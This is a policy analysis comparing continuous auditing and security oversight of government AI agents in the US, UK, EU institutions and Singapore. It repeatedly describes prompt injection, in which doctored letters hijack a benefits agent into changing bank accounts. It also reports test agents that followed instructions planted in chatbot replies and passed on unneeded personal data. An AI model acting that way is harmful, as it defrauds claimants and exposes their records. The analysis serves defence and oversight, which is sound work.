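*Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that Bill English, the chief information officer and chief AI officer of the inspector general's office at the General Services Administration, wants agencies to manage AI risk continuously. He argues that annual assessments no longer suffice for AI systems that can change significantly within weeks or months. GAO (2026) has likewise made continuous monitoring one of the five pillars of the strategy for its own use of AI.

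Simple arithmetic supports English. Suppose somebody widens an agent's permissions at a random time, auditors check every T months, and they publish their findings d months after each check. On average, the public learns of the change after:

T/2 + d

The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general released its *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) on 14 July 2026. The audit covers fiscal year 2025, which had ended nine and a half months earlier. On average, events during that fiscal year happened about 15 months before the audit's release. A supplier that replaced its model every six weeks would have replaced it about eleven times in 15 months.

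The evaluation of the Department of War (DoW), the new name for the Department of Defense, took even longer. The department's inspector general announced the fiscal 2025 review in December 2024, and DoW OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026) came out 19 months later. Even then, the results did not fully represent the department's overall rating.

Managers usually hear about problems before the public does, because auditors discuss their findings with them first. Inspectors general can also issue a warning in the middle of an audit. The National Archives' inspector general did this in a *Management Alert* about vulnerabilities that testers had found by attacking the agency's internal network during the fiscal 2026 evaluation. Alerts get findings to managers sooner, but they don't make the checks more frequent. If an office gave its AI agent access to the whole tax database the day after the testers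 left, the testers might not discover it for a year.

### What a continuous audit would examine

Some matters change slowly enough for a yearly review, such as who is accountable for an agent and whether managers have carried out earlier recommendations. Others can change in minutes. An inspector general could therefore check different things at different intervals. For the benefits agent, the schedule might look like this:

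| When | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Every day, automatically | New agents, new tools and wider permissions, compared with the approvals on file |
| After each change of model | The success rate of doctored letters, including new kinds |
| Every month | Whether the office can reconstruct selected actions from its logs |
| Every year | Accountability, policies, staffing and unresolved recommendations |

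The monthly check would work poorly if the auditor chose actions at random. If one action in a thousand results from a hijacking, a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including such an action (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). It would be better to start with the most dangerous actions, such as payments to a bank account that the agent had changed in the previous week.

Auditors would also need records that suppliers hold, so the agency's contracts would have to give auditors access to them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Agencies could record which contract terms gave auditors useful evidence and reuse those terms in later contracts.

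Frequent contact could weaken the auditor's independence. An auditor who told the office every morning which permissions to remove would in effect be helping to run its security, and at the end of the year would be judging the results of their own advice. If the auditor relied on the office's dashboard, they might see only what the office had chosen to measure.

Some precautions would reduce these risks. The auditor could have read-only access to the original records and write its own searches. The office would still be responsible for responding to alerts and deciding how to fix problems, and a different team could do the yearly evaluation. It also matters who hires the auditor. The Treasury's inspector general hired RMA, whereas under FedRAMP suppliers choose their own assessors. Extra review does not always provide a second opinion, though, because the inspector general's office reviewed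 RMA's work but stated that it did not intend to reach its own conclusion about the council's security.

Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that President Trump removed inspectors general and shrank their offices during the first year of his second term. An inspector general who fears dismissal might hesitate to publish frequent criticism of AI projects that the White House wants agencies to adopt quickly.

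### Too few people to check

The inspectors general of Cabinet departments are issuing fewer audits, according to the Partnership for Public Service, and three of their offices have lost at least a quarter of their staff. They could probably automate the daily checks in the schedule above, but would still need people to investigate the results.

The agencies they audit are short of people too. Rudolf Rojas, a technology programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let agents work without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework, an analysis of its networks and continuous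 monitoring.

Rojas was speaking at a conference, and one official's remark can't show how large the shortage is across government. But if the benefits agent handles 200 letters a day and a caseworker needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take almost 17 hours a day, enough to occupy two caseworkers full time. An office that adopted the agent to cope with staff cuts may not have two people available for this work.

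The conditions Rojas sets are sensible, but the inspector general's findings suggest that the department was not close to meeting them in early 2026. It had not authorised most of its AI systems, so it was not ready to let agents run unsupervised. Other officials disagree with Rojas. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that people should stay in the loop. Bordoloi reports that English considers agents too immature to make complex decisions without human oversight.

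If an office does not have the resources to have people check an agent's work, it can give the agent less to do. The benefits agent could sort letters and draft replies without review, while caseworkers checked only new bank details and proposed awards. This would take far less time than reading every letter and still cover the actions that could do the most harm.

### A central reviewer for high-impact systems

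*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the law professor Nicholas Caputo, proposes dividing the work among internal evaluators, external auditors and a central reviewer. Internal evaluators would make sure the agency kept a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system it relied on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would include test results, attempted attacks, a monitoring plan, a log of changes, the names of responsible officials and any contract terms that limited audits. GAO and inspectors general would check the internal evaluators' work. CAISI could specify what a dossier should contain.

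The central reviewer would concentrate on systems that affect many people or make high-stakes decisions, such as those about public benefits. Caputo compares it to the office in OMB that reviews major regulations. The central reviewer could also notice when several agencies had the same problem and share a solution, which separate inspectors general might miss.

If an agency had followed the audit rules and obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Otherwise, they would scrutinize the decision more closely. This would give agencies a stronger incentive to cooperate than a recommendation does, but it takes effect only when somebody sues. A claimant might sue over a missing payment, but probably not over an excessive permission that no attacker had used yet. The presumption could also protect an agency whose auditors had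 missed a serious flaw, though challengers could still win by proving the flaw existed.

The agency would have to update the dossier and give notice after a "material" change to a model. Caputo suggests judging materiality by whether the change affects outcomes, the system's reasoning, particular groups of people or the model's basic structure. These tests are better at detecting unfairness than weak security. A new model could approve the same share of claims as the old one, for the same reasons, and still be hijacked by five times as many doctored letters. To cover security, the tests would also need to include a higher hijacking rate, new tools and wider permissions.

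The central reviewer would need many skilled staff. If each review took one person two weeks, a team of ten would need 89 weeks to cover the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, and many of the systems would have changed by then. The reviewer could start with systems that can make payments or alter records without human approval, and rely on inspectors general for the rest.

Putting the reviewer in OMB would also create a conflict of interest, because OMB has told agencies to adopt AI faster. The Department of Agriculture's inspector general blamed the security gaps there on the priority on faster adoption. A reviewer inside OMB could come under pressure to approve systems quickly, much as FedRAMP did with its priority AI services. GAO, which answers to Congress and not to the White House, could provide a check by regularly re-examining a sample of the approved systems.

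## Independent security assessment in the UK government and the EU institutions

The UK government's GovAssure scheme, launched in April 2023, examines critical systems one at a time, whereas US inspectors general test a sample of an agency's systems and then grade the whole agency. EU Regulation 2023/2841 requires the EU's own institutions to assess their security at least every two years and to report serious incidents within a day. GovAssure and the EU regulation both apply to information systems in general, so they cover an AI agent only as part of such a system.

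### How GovAssure works

The Government Cyber Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs GovAssure. The scheme is for critical systems that handle information classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK's three levels. The Government Security Group's *GovAssure guidance* sets out five stages:

1. The organisation describes its mission and lists its essential services.
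2. It identifies the critical systems behind those services, decides how many to assess that year and sets a target for each.
3. It assesses the chosen systems itself.
4. A reviewer from outside the organisation checks the self-assessment against evidence.
5. The reviewer writes a final report, and the organisation draws up a targeted improvement plan.

The cycle takes most of a year. In 2025–26, organisations chose their systems in September and October and had until 31 March to submit the final reports, according to the Government Security Group's *GovAssure newsletters and updates*.

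If a UK department runs the benefits agent inside its case management system, nobody will review the agent unless the department names that system as critical and selects it for assessment that year. A department that assessed four of its 20 critical systems a year would take five years to cover them all. Under the Government Security Group's *Stage 3* guidance, the GovAssure team must sign off the scope before the self-assessment begins, so a central official has a chance to ask why the agent is missing.

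The department uses the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) for the self-assessment. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, wrote it for organisations that provide essential services. The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* has four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting the harm they do. The objectives contain 14 principles and 41 "contributing outcomes". Assessors rate each outcome as achieved, not achieved or, in some cases, partially achieved.

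Assessors base each judgement on a list of statements. An outcome normally counts as achieved only if all the positive statements are true, and it normally fails if any negative statement is true. One negative statement is that the organisation takes vendors' claims at face value. A department could fail that outcome if its only evidence that the benefits agent resisted prompt injection was the supplier's brochure, even if the rest of its paperwork was good. The NCSC intends the statements to inform expert judgement, though, so an assessor may accept a different protection that does the same job.

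The framework keeps the 41 results separate rather than combining them into one grade, so good staff training can't make up for poor access control, whereas it could in the averages that US inspectors general calculate. Each system has a target "profile", which specifies the outcomes it must achieve in full or in part. GovAssure has a Baseline profile and a more demanding Enhanced one. Under UK Government Security's *Government Cyber Security Policy Handbook*, the choice between them depends on the threats to the system, how critical the system and its data are, and whether it supports critical national infrastructure. A system that holds medical files and pays benefits to many people would be a strong candidate for the Enhanced profile.

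In stage 4, the reviewer reads the evidence, interviews staff, holds workshops and may ask for a technical demonstration. Under the Government Cyber Unit's *Stage 4* guidance (2026), reviewers must reach their own yes-or-no decision on every statement, explain any disagreement with the organisation, and make at least one recommendation for each outcome not fully achieved. A reviewer could ask the department to show that the agent's account cannot open the file of someone with no current claim. But the guidance does not call for reviewers to attack the system, so their report would not normally include a success rate for doctored letters. In an older version, also titled *Stage 4*, UK Government Security warned that the review does not provide full assurance and depends on an honest self-assessment.

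### The National Audit Office's baseline

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, drew on the early GovAssure results in January 2025. Its announcement, *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, reports that independent reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems by August 2024 and that these systems had significant gaps in their resilience. *Government cyber resilience*, a digest by Poland's audit office (NIK), gives 72 systems in 35 departments for the scheme's first year. The larger figure may include systems that had not yet been independently reviewed.

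The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) lists asset management, protective monitoring and response planning among the basic controls at low levels of maturity. A department would need the same three controls to find its AI agents, notice that one was misbehaving and shut it down. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security roles in government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker.

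Departments also told the NAO that they were using at least 228 "legacy" systems in March 2024, meaning obsolete systems that their owners can no longer properly support or protect. The government did not know how vulnerable these systems were to attack. Assured (2025), a trade publication, reports that 63 of the 228 had a red rating, which means that serious problems were both likely and damaging. It also reports that GovAssure had left legacy systems out because many of the recommended controls did not apply to them. This gap matters for agents because they often have to work with old databases. A reviewer might find the benefits agent well protected without examining the decades-old payment system that carries out its instructions.

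The NAO's findings were bad news, but having the data to reach them was progress. Assured points out that before GovAssure began, the government did not collect detailed and reliable data on its departments' resilience.

### What the 2026 plan changed

The government had intended all public bodies to be resilient to known methods of attack by 2030. It abandoned that date in DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), which it published in January, and called the cyber risk to the public sector "critically high". DSIT estimated that 28 per cent of the government's technology was legacy. (By coincidence, 63 of 228 is also 28 per cent, but that is the share of known legacy systems with a red rating.)

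The plan makes the top official of each organisation personally accountable for its cyber risk. It also gives the new Government Cyber Unit over £210 million of central investment and sets up a Technology Risk Group of senior officials to question organisations that manage their risks badly. The NAO receives updates twice a year on what the government has done about the NAO's recommendations.

DSIT sorts risks into two kinds, and an AI agent could pose either. Misconfigured technology is an organisational risk, which each department manages. The widespread adoption of new technology "such as generative AI" is a government-wide risk, for which DSIT's most senior official is responsible. A department letting its benefits agent search every case file looks like a misconfiguration, but the Government Cyber Unit should deal with the problem if thirty departments make the same mistake with the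 same product. The unit would first have to learn of all thirty cases, and DSIT does not ask departments in its plan to report their agents separately.

DSIT has also set a target for GovAssure that, in the phase starting in April 2029, two-thirds of assessed systems should meet at least 75 per cent of the outcomes in their profile. This is more realistic than the 2030 goal, but a third of systems could fall below 75 per cent, and the rest could still have large gaps. If a profile included all 41 outcomes, a system could miss ten and still count towards the target (31/41 ≈ 76 per cent). Those ten could include the outcomes on access and monitoring, which matter most for an agent.

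It is hard to tell whether security has improved since the NAO's report. The findings DSIT quotes in the plan are from GovAssure's first year, though the programme was entering its third, according to a UK Parliament record of the ministerial statement on the plan.

### What GovAssure asks about AI agents

The NCSC has addressed AI in the framework gradually. In 2024, DataGuidance reported that the NCSC had acknowledged the security problems of AI in automated decisions and would consider AI in more detail in later versions. Version 4.0 followed in August 2025. According to FutureScot, it still has no dedicated control for AI, but it adds a requirement for suitable controls and governance wherever an organisation uses automated decision-making technology. The benefits agent, which can trigger small payments without a caseworker, would fall under that requirement.

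A smaller change could matter just as much. The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), a record of the differences from version 3.2, shows that the NCSC revised the examples of events that should prompt a new risk assessment. To achieve the outcome on risk management in part, an organisation previously had to reassess its risks after events such as replacing a system or a change in the threat. The NCSC has now added "introducing new or emergent technologies". Under the old wording, a department that added an agent to its existing case management system could argue that it had not replaced anything. (Organisations aiming for full achievement already had to consider technical changes and changes of use.)

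GovAssure was slow to adopt these improvements. The Government Cyber Unit told reviewers to use version 3.2 for 2025–26, even though the NCSC had published version 4.0 before the cycle began. Councils, which have their own version of the process, faced a similar delay. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, explains in *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* that it told them to keep using the old framework for the time being because the NCSC had released the new one without the accompanying profiles.

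The most specific official advice on agents is the joint guidance of May 2026, which the NCSC helped to write. It recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The reviewers' instructions are three months older, but a reviewer who knew the guidance could still use it to question the benefits agent, because the framework leaves room for expert judgement.

No public source shows whether GovAssure has ever assessed an AI agent. The NAO and DSIT describe weaknesses across many systems but do not identify which, if any, used agents. The 58 systems in the NAO's baseline had been reviewed by August 2024, when few departments could have had agents in critical services.

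### Maturity assessments in the EU institutions

Regulation 2023/2841, *Measures for a high common level of cybersecurity* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), applies to the EU's own administration, from the European Commission to small specialist agencies. It sets up an Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board to oversee its implementation and gives a larger role to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service.

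Each institution had to set up a framework for managing cyber risk by April 2025, assess the maturity of its security by July, and by September take measures against the risks it had found. Its top management had to approve a cybersecurity plan by January 2026. The board states in its *Annual Report 2025* that all the institutions met the three 2025 deadlines. The next maturity assessments are due by July 2027.

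The assessment has to cover an institution's whole computing environment. This is a considerable advantage over GovAssure, which doesn't review agents in systems that nobody has selected. But the institution carries out the assessment itself, with help from an outside specialist where appropriate, so it will still miss any agent its managers don't know about.

For the first round, the board used the Essential Eight, an Australian model that grades eight basic protections, including installing security updates, keeping backups, requiring more than a password at login and restricting administrator privileges. The model suits ordinary office computers but would reveal little about an agent's security. An account doesn't need administrator privileges to read every case file, so an institution could earn a high grade for restricting them even if its agent had far more access than it needed. None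 of the eight protections deals with instructions hidden in a document.

The board had trouble with the model for other reasons. The institutions' systems vary widely, and some institutions already used different methods to measure maturity. In November 2025, the board asked a technical group for a revised approach. The group could add a few questions about agents before the 2027 round, such as how many there are, which files they can open and who last reviewed their permissions.

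The board's report mentions AI as a tool that attackers use and notes that the same group is collecting best practices on it, but does not mention agents. The 2025 assessments covered the whole computing environment, so they should have included any agent running at the time, but the published results do not show whether any assessment included one.

### Reporting incidents to CERT-EU

An institution that becomes aware of a significant incident must send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. Suppose the office that reimburses EU staff for medical bills uses a version of the benefits agent, and officials discover at nine on Tuesday morning that it has changed forty bank accounts overnight. They must send the warning by nine on Wednesday and the notification by nine on Friday.

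The duty applies only to significant incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the institution, or considerable damage to other people. Forty diverted payments might be too small a loss for a large institution, but leaking a colleague's psychiatric records could well count as considerable damage to that person. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity or availability of data or services, whether or not there is an attacker, so an agent that corrupted case files on its own initiative could trigger a report. Under the US rules on logs, by contrast, an agency might argue that such an agent had not "compromised" its network.

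The board counted eight significant incidents in 2025 by early November, fewer than in the previous year. Such a small number is a poor measure of security, particularly as CERT-EU sent a record number of threat alerts that year. By mid-November, it had already sent more than its usual annual total of about 180.

CERT-EU can also look for problems before they become incidents. In July 2025, it asked every institution for information from its inventory of systems, and it could ask about agents in the same way. It offers penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, so the medical expenses office could ask it to test the agent with doctored bills. It has also piloted security monitoring outside office hours, when nobody at the office would be watching the agent. But only the inventory request reaches every institution, and skilled staff are scarce. An assessment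 of the institutions' budget needs concluded that they would need about 75 per cent more cyber security staff by 2027.

### The data protection supervisor and the AI Act

The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces data protection law within the EU institutions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also made it the market surveillance authority for AI systems that the institutions develop or use, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The supervisor therefore has legal authority specifically over AI, unlike the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board and GovAssure's reviewers.

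The act's main security requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their purpose, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A high-risk system must keep logs, allow human oversight and resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. A doctored letter is one way to attempt this, so the supervisor would have good reason to ask how often such letters succeed.

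Access to sensitive files does not by itself make a system high-risk. An agent that decides claims for public benefits probably qualifies, while one that only sorts the same files and drafts replies may not, even if an attacker could use it to steal every medical record. An agent for staff medical expenses is borderline. Timing is also a problem, because the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

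Data protection law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out, because it applies whenever an institution handles personal data. The supervisor can demand to see how a system uses the data and can ban the institution from processing it. These powers would be most useful against excessive permissions. If the medical expenses agent could read the files of people who had made no claim, the supervisor could object to that access before anyone misused it.

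### One agent under both regimes

The table shows how the UK and EU arrangements apply to the agent with access to case files. The agent handles disability benefits in the UK example and staff medical expenses in the EU example.

| Problem | In the UK | In the EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has listed the agent | The GovAssure team may notice when it approves the scope, but only for systems selected that year | The maturity assessment should include it, but the institution compiles its own list |
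| The agent can open every case file | A reviewer can check its access if the system is in scope | The Essential Eight may miss it; the data protection supervisor can investigate |
| A doctored letter misleads the model | Reviewers do not have to test for this | CERT-EU can test for it if the office asks; the AI Act requires resistance only in high-risk systems |
| The supplier replaces the model | The next review may be years away | The next assessment may be two years away |
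| The agent changes forty bank accounts overnight | The department manages the incident outside GovAssure | The office must warn CERT-EU within 24 hours if the incident is significant |

Both regimes are weakest on doctored letters and new models, because they mostly examine how an organisation manages its systems and seldom observe how a system responds to an attack. The UK may improve on the last row, because DSIT plans a single store of incident reports from across government and wants all public bodies that report incidents to describe them in common terms by April 2029. DSIT could then count reported cases of prompt injection if those terms included it.

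### Independence, publication and power to compel

GovAssure assessments are more independent than the EU's maturity assessments. Lead departments and organisations with critical national infrastructure must hire an independent assessor, and from 2026–27 only firms in an NCSC audit scheme may do the work. Other organisations can use peer review. The assessed organisation still buys the review, and the Government Cyber Unit tells reviewers to revise the report until both sides agree on it. These discussions can correct misunderstandings, but they also let a department try to soften a finding that its AI agent has too much access.

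The EU's board consists mainly of representatives of the institutions it supervises, although an institution with its own seat cannot vote on measures against itself. The board is considering peer reviews, which would at least bring in officials from elsewhere. The data protection supervisor and the European Court of Auditors provide more independent scrutiny. In 2022, the Court found that the institutions' preparedness did not match the threats they faced. The National Audit Office (NAO) provides a similar outside check in the UK. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons, according to the NAO's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025).

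Neither regime publishes much. The sample report in UK Government Security's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026) is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, and officials will send the lessons from GovAssure's first year only to people with a government email address, according to UK Government Security's *GovAssure* downloads page. The EU board publishes an annual report that covers deadlines met and the number of incidents, but not maturity levels. Both regimes could safely publish how many agents their assessors had examined and how many of those had excessive permissions, because the good reasons for keeping a list of a system's weaknesses secret don't apply to totals.

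The UK relies mainly on pressure within government. The Technology Risk Group can call a department's top official to account, and the Government Cyber Unit may make some central services compulsory. In RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026), an expert from the defence think tank suggests the government timed its plan partly to soften criticism that its cyber security bill left out most of the public sector. The expert notes that the EU included public bodies in its equivalent law for member states.

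The EU institutions have a legal duty to comply, and the board can respond in stages if one does not. It can send a reasoned opinion, issue a warning with a deadline, recommend an audit or request one by an outside firm, and inform the Court of Auditors. It can also recommend that other institutions and member states temporarily stop sending data to the institution. It cannot impose a fine or order an institution to switch off an agent. In June 2025, the board was still discussing the format and timing of these measures, so they are largely untested.

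The data protection supervisor can do more. Under the AI Act, it can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and up to €750,000 for other violations. It has also used its older powers against the Commission, the largest institution. In March 2024, it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law and ordered the Commission to suspend certain transfers of data outside Europe by December. The Commission changed its arrangements, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025, 16 months after the order. The case concerned where personal data went, not whether someone could hijack the software.

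## Singapore's rules for agents in government

Singapore has published guidance specifically on AI agents, whereas GovAssure and the EU regulation cover an agent only as part of a wider system. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and technology, advises organisations on governing their agents. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) advises them on defending agents against attackers. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds and supports government systems and has its own method for assessing agents. According to The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, GovTech has 3,900 employees, serves more than 50 public agencies and places about 1,600 engineers inside them.

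In November 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament that it was taking a "careful approach" to introducing agents in government because their mistakes can have cascading consequences (MDDI, 2025). By October 2026, agencies were running trials (Tan, 2026).

### IMDA's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a voluntary framework for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA released the first version in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its reply, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance. In November the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according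 to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

The framework begins with limiting risk before deployment. IMDA asks organisations to consider how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The benefits agent is high-risk on both measures because it reads medical records, makes payments that are hard to reverse and takes in documents from strangers. The six-agency guidance would keep such an agent away from this work. IMDA sets no such general limit, but says that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better, and that organisations must decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

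Where possible, IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces to instructions in the agent's prompt, which a doctored letter can contradict.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and listed in a central catalogue. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The agent would still need narrower permissions than that person and a limit on how many files it can open. A caseworker with permission to open 50,000 files might open 20 a day, while an agent with the same permission could copy them all overnight.

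### Checking the human checks

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

A checkpoint is of little use if reviewers approve everything, so IMDA wants organisations to audit their human oversight regularly. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. A caseworker who approves new bank details in four seconds has probably not read the letter. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean reviewers are careless or the agent is usually right.

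An auditor could distinguish between the two by planting some false requests and blocking any resulting payments. If caseworkers approved 7 out of 20 planted requests, the checkpoint would have missed 35 per cent of them. This would be a more direct measure of whether oversight works than either of IMDA's indicators.

Deciding which actions need approval can also be difficult. One of the framework's case studies is Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The agent completes about 60 per cent of these without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits some of its actions every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the riskiest 10 per cent. Dayos classes everything in the first group as fully reversible. However, if the agent grants access by mistake, Dayos can withdraw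 the access but cannot retrieve files that someone has already copied. An office should therefore consider whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

### Testing and changes

IMDA recommends repeatedly testing an agent's whole workflow before deployment, including which tools it calls and with what permissions. In October 2026 it added a starter kit for these tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

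After deployment, IMDA advises organisations to expand an agent's use gradually, set alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts, and keep failure records that nobody can delete. It also says that model updates should trigger a review and may need a full one. This is stricter than FedRAMP's approach, under which a supplier might treat a model update as routine and send no notice. But an office that rents its agent could follow IMDA's advice only if the supplier told it about updates, so its contract would need to require that notice.

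### From capabilities to controls

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework helps a central team decide which protections a particular agent needs. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) explain in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that it looks at an agent's components, such as its model and memory; the system's design, such as its access controls; and the agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can take on its own. They focus on capabilities because many tools do the same thing, one tool can do many things, and a separate rule for every tool would soon be out of date.

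A register links each capability, component and design feature to specific risks. Each risk must state how a failure happens (the agent makes a mistake, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions) and what harm results. The register links each risk to controls at three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, organisations should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems.

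Khoo and colleagues work through a hypothetical agent called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports:

1. The team lists its capabilities, which are planning, conversation and internet search.
2. The register gives 38 risks for these capabilities and for the agent's components and design.
3. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Prompt injection through a malicious website gets 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no access to the system.
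4. The team keeps the risks that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten remain.
5. The register lists 17 controls for those ten risks, which the team must adopt or adapt. Those for prompt injection include filtering web content before it reaches the model.
6. The team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since a filter trained on old attacks may miss new ones.

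The organisation chooses the thresholds in the fourth step, and they greatly affect how many risks require controls. The next table applies two sets of thresholds to the benefits agent, using scores made up for illustration. The stricter set is the one Khoo and colleagues give for a second hypothetical agent, which writes and deploys software.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Controls needed at thresholds of 3 and 4? | Controls needed at thresholds of 3 and 3? |
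|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctored letter gets a bank account changed | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent emails one claimant's diagnosis to another | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| The agent deletes every open case file | 5 | 2 | No | No |
| Repeated queries slow down the tax database | 2 | 4 | No | No |

An office could avoid dealing with the misdirected diagnosis by raising one threshold by a point. Neither policy requires controls for the deletion of every case file, because a risk has to pass both thresholds. Some basic protections that the framework expects of every agent might still prevent the deletion, but it would be safer to require controls for any risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

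The scores are also judgements. Testers could improve them by measuring how often doctored letters hijack the agent. They would need to repeat the test after each model update, because an update could change that rate without changing the agent's list of capabilities.

The method is practical for a government with many agents. Developers can declare an agent's capabilities on a simple form, which a central team then checks. If every agency used the same form, officials could quickly find all the agents that can make payments, for example. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes an open-source tool, built by GovTech, that produces a risk report from a description of the agent. But Khoo and colleagues leave testing the register's risks and controls against evidence to future work, so a completed assessment shows that a team followed the method, not that the agent resists attack.

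### The Cyber Security Agency's guidance

CSA launched its *Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* in October 2025. MDDI told Parliament that the addendum gives practical guidance on mapping an agent's workflows and applying controls throughout the agent's life. IMDA refers organisations to it for threat modelling, which is working out the steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, which is following untrusted data through the system to see what it can affect.

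For the benefits agent, a security team would start by marking the claimant's letter as untrusted, then trace where its text goes. The text goes to the model, which may copy some of it into its case notes and use it in a request to the payment system. Both the notes and the payment system would therefore need protection from text in uploaded documents. The team would have to repeat the tracing whenever someone connected a new tool.

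In the same reply to Parliament, MDDI said that "periodic audits are not enough" and urged organisations to adopt continuous monitoring and automated detection.

On 6 November 2026 the three bodies also published joint guidance on using personal AI agents safely, which CSA announced in its *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026). IMDA had already drawn on GovTech's and CSA's experience for a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations not to use OpenClaw unmodified on systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to install it on work devices that hold such data. Each organisation decides whether to follow this advice.

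### Trials in government

GovTech began with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave its own staff Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and in April 2026 it added Claude Code. IMDA reports that GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks, then limited the agents to less critical systems with less access to data. It also barred them from using the Model Context Protocol to connect to other tools.

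During this phase GovTech set up central logging and a way to connect to approved tools from inside a sandbox, and had testers attack these protections. By mid-2026 it was starting to extend the assistants to programmers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. It found that constant requests for approval were a burden, so it let users choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without approval. This is sensible if the sandbox is secure, because it replaces a tired reviewer with a technical limit. IMDA's account doesn't include the number of incidents or a hijacking rate, so it is hard to tell how well the protections worked.

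GovTech, CSA and IMDA also worked with Google to test agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They tried the agents on three tasks: checking the quality of government websites, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

The social assistance test checked whether the agent would leave out personal details that an application did not need. In a significant number of cases, it included them. Its logged reasoning sometimes described the details as relevant and sometimes included the assumption that it had to pass on all the information it had. For the chatbot task, the testers considered an attacker who builds a malicious chatbot and puts instructions in its replies. In some runs, the agent followed such instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. A list of approved websites could prevent this.

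These results are useful because the agents failed at realistic government tasks. But IMDA's summary describes the failures as happening in "some instances" and "a significant number of cases", so an overseer could not use it to compare an agent with a later version.

GovTech's largest project is a set of tools called AI Assistant Desk, which is meant to give all 150,000 public officers a secure digital assistant. It includes a registry that tracks who owns each agent and what it does. GovTech can also set rules that stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside government. These rules stay in place when GovTech replaces an outside supplier's AI tool. The Straits Times reported that some officers were testing the tools before a wider release planned for later in 2026.

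The registry could fill a gap in many of the US and European arrangements, which rely on agencies to list their own agents. It could also show whether an agent does more than its developers declared. If developers stated on the ARC form that a benefits agent only read files, and the registry showed the agent changing them, GovTech could investigate that day. An agent that an officer installed without permission might still be missing from the registry.

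GovTech is also automating penetration tests on about 2,000 government systems that hold citizens' data and transactions. Its chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said a manual test can take a couple of months. If each test took one team two months, testing all 2,000 systems every year would require more than 300 teams. Automation makes frequent testing feasible, but to cover agents, the tests would have to use doctored documents as well as look for ordinary software flaws.

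### The builder as assessor

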